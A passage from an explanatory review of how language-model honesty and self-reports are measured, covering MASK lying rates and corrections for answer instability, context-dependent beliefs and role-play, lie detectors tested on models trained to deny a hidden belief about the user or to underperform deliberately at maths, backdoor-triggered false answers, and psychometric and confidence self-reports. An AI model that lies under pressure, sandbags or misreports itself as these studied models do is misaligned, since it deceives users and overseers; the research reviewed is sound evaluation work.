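Those models are now old, and many newer ones score much better. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning mode on had reached 95.3 on Scale AI's leaderboard by September 2025. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests, lists 2026 scores of 95.4 for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3 for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Sonnet 4.6. But in the replication project, most of seven newer models still fitted the old pattern of lower honesty with more computing power, while two were clearly more honest than expected from that pattern.

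xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the rate of lying on a modified version of MASK fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20. The company suggests that better instruction-following may explain the improvement. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the rates are only 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but these come from a version that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the drop from 27% came from the models and how much from the new scoring rule.

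Noise matters more at these low rates. If every answer had a stability of 0.95, a model unaffected by pressure would appear to lie on 4.3% of the examples with a belief check, which is close to the rate for Mythos Preview. The best models are probably steadier than that on simple facts. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when Ok and colleagues repeated their questions. If every answer were that stable, a model unaffected by pressure would still appear to lie on about 0.8% of examples. That is more than the rate for Grok 4.5, so a difference of one percentage point between two current models is weak evidence that one is more honest.

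Companies have also used the score's absolute level, and such errors matter more there than in a ranking. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post from 2025, xAI set a limit of 50% on the dishonesty rate and a week later announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. Noise is not a plausible explanation for exceeding the limit, because it tends to lower rates that high.

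### Correcting for instability

An evaluator can measure the mismatch without pressure and correct for it. This takes one more neutral reply per example, preferably to a prompt with the same task and format as the pressure prompt but no incentive to lie. In the crucible seller example, the prompt could keep the job and the buyer's question but drop the reason to favour platinum.

Let m₀ be the mismatch rate under this baseline prompt and m₁ the rate under pressure, both among examples with a belief. If pressure reverses a yes-or-no answer with probability L, then

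m₁ = m₀(1 − L) + (1 − m₀)L

and therefore

L = (m₁ − m₀) / (1 − 2m₀)

In the table, the model that reverses 40% of its answers and has a stability of 0.9 has mismatch rates of 0.101 at baseline and 0.420 under pressure, from which the formula recovers L = 0.40. Subtracting the baseline would give 0.32, which is too low because pressure sometimes turns an accidental contradiction back into agreement.

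The correction becomes useless when answers are very unstable. At a stability of 0.6, the two rates are 0.446 and 0.489, and the formula divides their small difference by 0.11, which multiplies any sampling error by about nine. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of L would be about 0.03 at a stability of 0.9 and about 0.39 at 0.6. This loss of precision is the kind of problem expected under the weak form of the claim, and an evaluator can calculate when the estimate becomes too imprecise to use.

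#### Repeating the pressure prompt

Lying@10 makes poor use of the extra information in ten statements under pressure compared with one. In the 2025 results, Llama 3.2 1B's P(lie) rose from 13.1% on one run to 35.8% on Lying@10, while Grok 2's rose only from 63.0% to 71.2%. Some of the small model's increase may be occasional deliberate lying, but a model with unstable answers would show a large increase even if it never lied.

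Counting an example as a lie only if most of the ten statements contradict the belief would nearly eliminate false positives when answers are fairly stable. If each statement has a 10% chance of contradicting the belief by accident, six or more will do so in about 0.015% of examples, while at least one will do so in 65%. With a stability of 0.6, however, the majority rule still gives a false positive 17% of the time. It would also miss a model that deliberately lied on one run in five. To detect occasional lying, the evaluator should also run the baseline prompt ten times and compare the two contradiction rates over many examples.

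That comparison also works for answers too unstable to count as beliefs. Suppose a model answers no on four of ten neutral runs and on all ten runs under pressure. Its neutral answers would usually fail MASK's belief check, so the example would count in favour of its honesty. But a difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so pressure has very probably changed the model's answers. It would be wrong to call the change a lie, because the model had no settled belief to contradict, but anyone who relies on the model in such situations still has reason to be wary.

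#### Scoring only held beliefs

In an additional analysis, Ren and colleagues left out examples in which the model had no belief. This prevents a model from scoring better because it is confused, but it does not remove accidental contradictions. In the table above, the unaffected model with a stability of 0.6 would appear to lie on 45% of the remaining examples.

It also means different models are tested on different propositions. A small model may hold steady beliefs only about very familiar facts, while a large one also holds them about obscure facts, where a falsehood may be harder to detect. A fair comparison would use only propositions on which every model has a belief, but including a single weak model could then rule out most of the benchmark.

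### Beliefs that depend on context

Suppose the crucible seller says on all 100 neutral runs that tungsten has the higher melting point, and on all 100 runs under pressure that platinum does. Each answer is stable in the ordinary sense. The model might be lying or playing a character, or the pressure prompt might have changed its belief. More runs would not distinguish these explanations.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is a general problem for tests that infer a belief in one context and assume the model keeps it in another. They think models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. In one experiment, they told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and Gemini kept up the new identity under most questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did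 not have the same effect, which suggests to the researchers that the original prompt had really changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere, though false.

For MASK, role-play seems the more likely problem. In one of its scenarios, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote the reply as a scene from a story, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. Under MASK's rules this is a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed there was a President to deceive.

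They also asked four Google models whether MASK's system prompts resembled prompts from real use. Three rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a set of genuine prompts. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the MASK character and identify itself correctly. Both results are only suggestive, because a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until asked.

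xAI's newer scoring rule answers this objection by excluding responses in which the model is obviously aware that it is playing a role. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of deceptive intent, but it carries a risk. MASK includes tasks such as writing disinformation, where the text could mislead its eventual readers whether or not the model regarded the task as fiction.

Asking about belief in the conversation where the suspected lie occurs can reduce the dependence on context. Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's statements with a question designed to remove the pressure, and its admissions and denials of lying agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK classed as honest or lying. About 67% of those cases were lies, so a model that always admitted to lying would have scored about 67%. GPT-4o did better, but it may sometimes have realized that a statement was false only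 when it reread it.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) collected the belief in the same response as the statement. Three open models answered questions and reported how likely each answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. A separate model read the reasoning and flagged deceptive responses. On 334 MASK items, it flagged 8% to 28% of responses to prompts that did not ask for a falsehood. For two of the models, low reported belief helped identify this unrequested deception, with AUROCs of up to 0.89. Belief usually remained low when the researchers showed the model its answer in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions.

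Random variation between runs can't easily explain why the models rated their deceptive responses noticeably lower than their usual answers. Xia and colleagues found that models state nearly the same confidence in conflicting answers to the same question. If the deceptive responses had come from random variation, the models should have rated them almost as highly as their usual answers.

However, reported belief can fail as a check. Asad and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained a harmless trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be true. The training may have changed their beliefs, or it may have taught them to misreport those beliefs as well.

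### Models with verified beliefs

Researchers often test lie-detection methods on models they have trained to hide something. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to deny that it knows a secret may have learned only to produce the denial.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 new test models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some believed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly at mathematics in English or had another hidden habit. They dropped a fourteenth model because it did not lie consistently enough.

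Their definition of lying requires the model to know, in the same context, that it is lying, so they kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. In one response, the model reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing this, then tells the user it has no information about their gender. The belief and the contradictory statement come from the same run, so the evaluator does not have to assume that a belief carries over from a neutral conversation.

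The models had learned from examples that included this kind of reasoning, so they might have been reproducing the words without holding the belief. To test this, Cooney and colleagues gave them new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For instance, "I was very pleased" ends differently in French if the speaker is a woman. The older Qwen version acted on the intended gender in 60% of such cases, and the newer one in 78%. An earlier model from other researchers, trained to treat the user as female, assumed a male user 23% of the time. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

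At a rate of 60%, the belief may still have been present in the other 40% of cases, because a model could often answer acceptably without using it. But the rate leaves some doubt about how settled the belief is, and the researchers describe their verification as probabilistic.

Three lie detectors, some existing and some new, that use a model's internal activity or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on lies requested by a prompt. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A separate model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but that result is partly circular because the researchers had selected the lies by checking that the reasoning revealed them. Cooney and colleagues recognize a wider version of this problem. To prove that a model is lying, a researcher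 must already be able to detect what it believes, so a test with verified lies can contain only lies that someone can detect.

The verified transcripts are nevertheless a counterexample to the strong form of the claim. If a model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and then replies that it doesn't know, that is good evidence that it lied on that run, even if it would have told the truth on the next one. Evaluators need stable answers only when they have to infer the model's belief from other runs, as in MASK.

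Evidence from a single run depends on the model's reasoning being readable and reflecting what the model is doing. Smith and colleagues warn that written reasoning is not always faithful, and that future models may be able to deceive without writing out their plans. For those models, evaluators would again have to rely on answers from other conversations, or on actions that conflict with what the model says.

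## Self-reports that are repeatable but uninformative

Models' descriptions of how they generally behave can stay nearly the same between runs and still not match what the models do, so unstable answers cannot explain the mismatch.

### A consistent questionnaire and inconsistent behaviour

Juan Manuel Contreras built the questionnaire in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* because earlier ones were written for people and might have covered the wrong traits. Its 300 original items are about things that language models do, such as giving more background than the user asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation. Contreras kept 100 of the items, which formed five scales.

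To measure behaviour, he gave the models 20 everyday requests, four for each scale, and collected five responses from every model to every request. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 of these 2,500 responses on all five traits. In the table, the correlation between runs compares each model's scores from the first 15 runs with those from the last 15. The last column gives the highest correlation with human ratings that the noise in both measures would allow, calculated with the attenuation formula.

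| Scale | Alpha | Correlation between runs | Correlation with human ratings | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Deference | 0.974 | 0.965 | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | 0.936 | 0.975 | −0.14 | 0.78 |
| Boldness | 0.930 | 0.992 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings of their responses (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Three language models also rated all the responses, and their ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.51 on average. The models being rated therefore differed in ways that observers could detect, and noisy ratings do not explain the low correlation. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

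Verbosity was a partial exception. Self-reports of verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote, and the interval for this correlation also included zero.

The evidence is stronger for the average than for any one trait. With 25 models, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.4 in either direction, and on the four requests aimed at guardedness the correlation was 0.35 instead of −0.14. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. When Contreras presented the same traits as scenarios with four possible responses, the models' scores were almost unrelated to their scores on the ordinary items (average correlation −0.07). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found an inconsistent relationship between self-ratings and behaviour within individual models. For several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with lower behaviour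 scores.

The results also depend on who does the rating. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people, so an evaluator who used only model raters would have concluded that this scale worked. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for testing several scales), and it looked stronger before Contreras corrected a scoring error. He had reversed items according to how he wrote them rather than how they actually related to each scale, so the scores still mixed items that pointed in opposite directions. The reliability coefficients did not reveal the error because he had calculated them from correctly aligned items.

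### What rewording changed

The earlier study of 45 questionnaires found that one dimension accounted for nearly half the variance between models. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski et al., 2026) splits that dimension into two scales of 24 items. Scale A measures how readily a model claims distress, loss of control and personal flaws. Scale B measures how readily it claims warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning.

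Each item had three forms: the original, a paraphrase, and a new statement about a different sign of the same trait. For example, one item's paraphrase was "I struggle to put my thoughts into words", and its new statement was about being unable to answer clearly when asked what is on one's mind. Forty-one models answered all three forms.

| What changed between the two measurements | Scores compared | Correlation across models |
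|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Single items | 0.57–0.82 |
| Eight months passed | Single items | 0.56 |
| Eight months passed | Whole scales | 0.93 |
| The form of the items | Whole scales, same trait | 0.84 |
| The trait | Whole scales | 0.27 |
| The instruction | Whole scales | 0.60 for A, 0.43 for B |

The scale scores therefore stayed stable after both the delay and the rewording of items. They were much less stable under a new instruction to answer about the model's own "functional analog" of each human state, which changed how the models ranked.

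Results for individual items depended heavily on wording. For each item, the researchers calculated the ratio of how much models differed when answering as themselves to how much they differed when simulating a typical person. A high ratio seemed to mark items that revealed something about how a model presents itself. The new ratios correlated with those from the original study at 0.54 for identical text, 0.39 for paraphrases and 0.11 for new statements. The 0.54 correlation is about as high as the noise in single items allows, so most of the decline comes from the changes in wording. A striking answer to one such item is therefore weak evidence about the model, even if the model repeats it.

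The questionnaire also included two pairs of opposites, such as "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed". A model that agrees with both statements in a pair is probably agreeing regardless of content. This agreement bias correlated with scale A at 0.44 to 0.64, depending on the form. In a second sample of 183 open models, scales A and B correlated at 0.36, but controlling for agreement bias reduced this to 0.03. The correction is rough because it relies on only four items to measure the bias.

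Scale A also seems to reflect what models have learned to say about themselves. The quarter of models with the lowest scores endorsed distress items at 0.19 out of 1 when answering as themselves, but at 0.47 when simulating a person. The highest-scoring quarter gave nearly the same answers in both roles (0.54 and 0.58). One Qwen3.5 model scored 0.47 before it was trained to be an assistant and 0.08 afterwards, though the two versions also answered in different formats. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that self-reports mainly reflect response policies shaped by training, but they did not test whether the scores predict behaviour.

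### How response styles inflate reliability

Agreement bias can raise a reliability coefficient because it is consistent. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, represent an answer on a scale with midpoint m as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

where θ is the trait, b is a bias towards one end of the scale and e is noise. The keying k is +1 for an item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed item such as "I keep my cool". The trait moves answers to the two items in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

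Suppose that the trait has a variance of 0.09 across models, the bias 0.49 and the noise 1. If a scale has ten items that all point the same way, the trait and the bias both count as real differences:

α = 10 × 0.58 / (10 × 0.58 + 1) = 0.85

Bias accounts for 84% of the apparent signal, although this looks like a good measure of the trait. Reversing five of the items lowers alpha to 0.19 for the same models.

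Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in 56 models. On scales with few or no reversed items, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales it fell to around zero, and on one task it was −0.52. The low values understate how well the total score measures the trait, because averaging over balanced items cancels the bias. In the invented example, 47% of the variance in the balanced total comes from the trait, even though alpha is 0.19.

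A more direct test correlates each respondent's average answer to ordinary items with their average answer to reversed items. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. If trait and bias are independent, the share of variance due to bias is (1 + r)/2, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across five personality traits, the models' share ranged from 81% to 90%. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items. The ten proprietary models had about half as much bias as the open ones.

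Agreement bias probably explains little of the reliability of Contreras's questionnaire. About half of the items he wrote were reversed. On the final scales, reversed items gave similar results to ordinary ones, although the boldness and verbosity scales kept few reversed items.

A better explanation is that training teaches models a standard answer. If each developer trains its models on a slightly different description of a good assistant, the models will differ consistently in how they describe themselves, even if the training does not change their behaviour to match. All 25 models denied being deferential, with average scores below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

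*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether a model's description of itself is specific to that model. A model's answers about itself predicted its measured behaviour with a score of 0.24. Its answers about capable AI agents in general predicted that behaviour about as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35). The self-descriptions contained some information about how language models behave, but almost none about how one model differs from another.

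*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found stable, model-specific information in repeated questionnaires. This is compatible with the result above, because a consistent profile can identify the model that produced it without describing that model's behaviour.

### A model that always says 95%

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right and states 95% confidence every time. Repeating the questions produces the same 1,000 figures, so agreement between runs is perfect. The calibration error is 0.25 and the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is

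0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27

which is worse than the 0.21 it would get by always saying 70%.

If a model gives the same confidence figure for every question, the reliability coefficient for telling questions apart is undefined because the figures have no variance. If a second model always gives 90 and a third always gives 80, every question ranks the three models in the same order, so alpha for telling models apart is exactly 1. A model could also have perfect reliability for telling questions apart without its figures being useful, by always giving 95 when a question contains a number and 90 when it doesn't, whether or not it can answer correctly.

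Small models come close to reporting the same confidence every time. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of their confidence figures were 95 or higher, and two models never went below 50. The AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so the few lower figures carried a little information. Confidence averaged over the seven models also tended to be higher on easier questions (rank correlation 0.50).

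### Screening confidence before interpreting it

Clinicians have a similar problem with people who answer "true" to every item on a personality inventory. Tests such as the MMPI-3 therefore include validity scales, which clinicians check before they interpret anything else. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, adapts this procedure to models that keep or withdraw their answers. The screen flags three patterns:

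| Pattern | Invalid if |
|---|---|
| The model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers | The lower end of the 95% interval is above 90% |
| The model withdraws at least half of its right answers | The lower end of the interval is above 40% |
| The model withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones | The interval for the difference excludes zero |

If a model shows one of these patterns but the interval is too wide, the result is indeterminate. To count as valid, a model must also withdraw wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. A simulated model that kept a random 80% of its answers passed about half the time without this rule and only 2% to 3% of the time with it.

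The model that always says 95% fails at any cut-off between high and low confidence. If 95 counts as high, it keeps every wrong answer, and if 95 counts as low, it withdraws every right one. With few errors, however, the first pattern is hard to establish. When a model keeps all n of its wrong answers, the lower end of the interval that Cacioli uses is

n / (n + 1.96²)

This first exceeds 0.90 at 35 errors. If the model keeps exactly 95% of its wrong answers, the screen requires 139 errors. With a cut-off of 90, the screen classifies the constant model as invalid if it makes 300 errors in 1,000 questions, but as indeterminate if it makes only 20.

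Cacioli applied the screen to the 20 models from the keep-or-withdraw battery, using 452 questions. Fifteen models were classed as valid, four as indeterminate and one, DeepSeek-R1, as invalid because it withdrew 95% of its right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but it made too few errors to be classed as invalid.

These figures come from the corrected second version of the paper, which leaves out the free-text questions. For DeepSeek-R1, it gives a correlation of +0.03 between keeping an answer and being right, based on only six errors. The first version and a companion paper, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), reported that R1's choices were strongly inverted, with a correlation of −0.80. R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions, and the software recorded each refusal as a wrong answer that the model had kept and bet on. As with the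 artificial 50s in Cacioli's atlas, the most dramatic result came from values the software had supplied.

The screen has other limits. Cacioli set several of its rules using the same data, and only six of the 20 verdicts stayed the same at least 90% of the time on random halves of the questions. He also withdrew a claim that the screen predicts how much a model's accuracy improves when it leaves out low-confidence answers, because he had tested the claim on the same answers the screen used.

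Whether a model's stated confidence counts as valid depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 50, 24 of the 33 models in the atlas were invalid, while at cut-offs from 90 to 95, 28 or 29 were valid. A model can also pass with an AUROC barely above chance, as Gemma 3 12B did at a cut-off of 95 with an AUROC of 0.505. Evaluators should therefore choose the cut-off in advance, preferably the one that users will apply, and report the AUROC as well.

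### The objection that these are trained policies

The screen tests only whether confidence carries information about which answers are right. A policy of keeping 99% of answers regardless of correctness fails, as would a random number generator. A sceptic could object that "validity" is the wrong word here, because decisions to keep, withdraw or bet are outputs of a trained policy, so there is no introspective report that could be distorted. Cacioli accepts that the outputs are policies but replies that the screen does not require introspection.

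The reply is sound for confidence, because users can benefit from a figure that tracks correctness however the model produces it. But it means that passing the screen is no evidence of self-knowledge. A model that withdrew its answers to long questions might pass only because long questions are harder. The reply also depends on having an answer key. Evaluators need samples of behaviour to check reports of disposition, as in Contreras's study, and they have no agreed standard for checking claims about inner experience.

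An evaluator with a set of known lies could screen reports of honesty in the same way, using the lies in place of wrong answers. A model trained to say it was honest after every reply would give a perfectly repeatable report, and the evaluator would need at least 35 of the model's lies to show that the report was uninformative.
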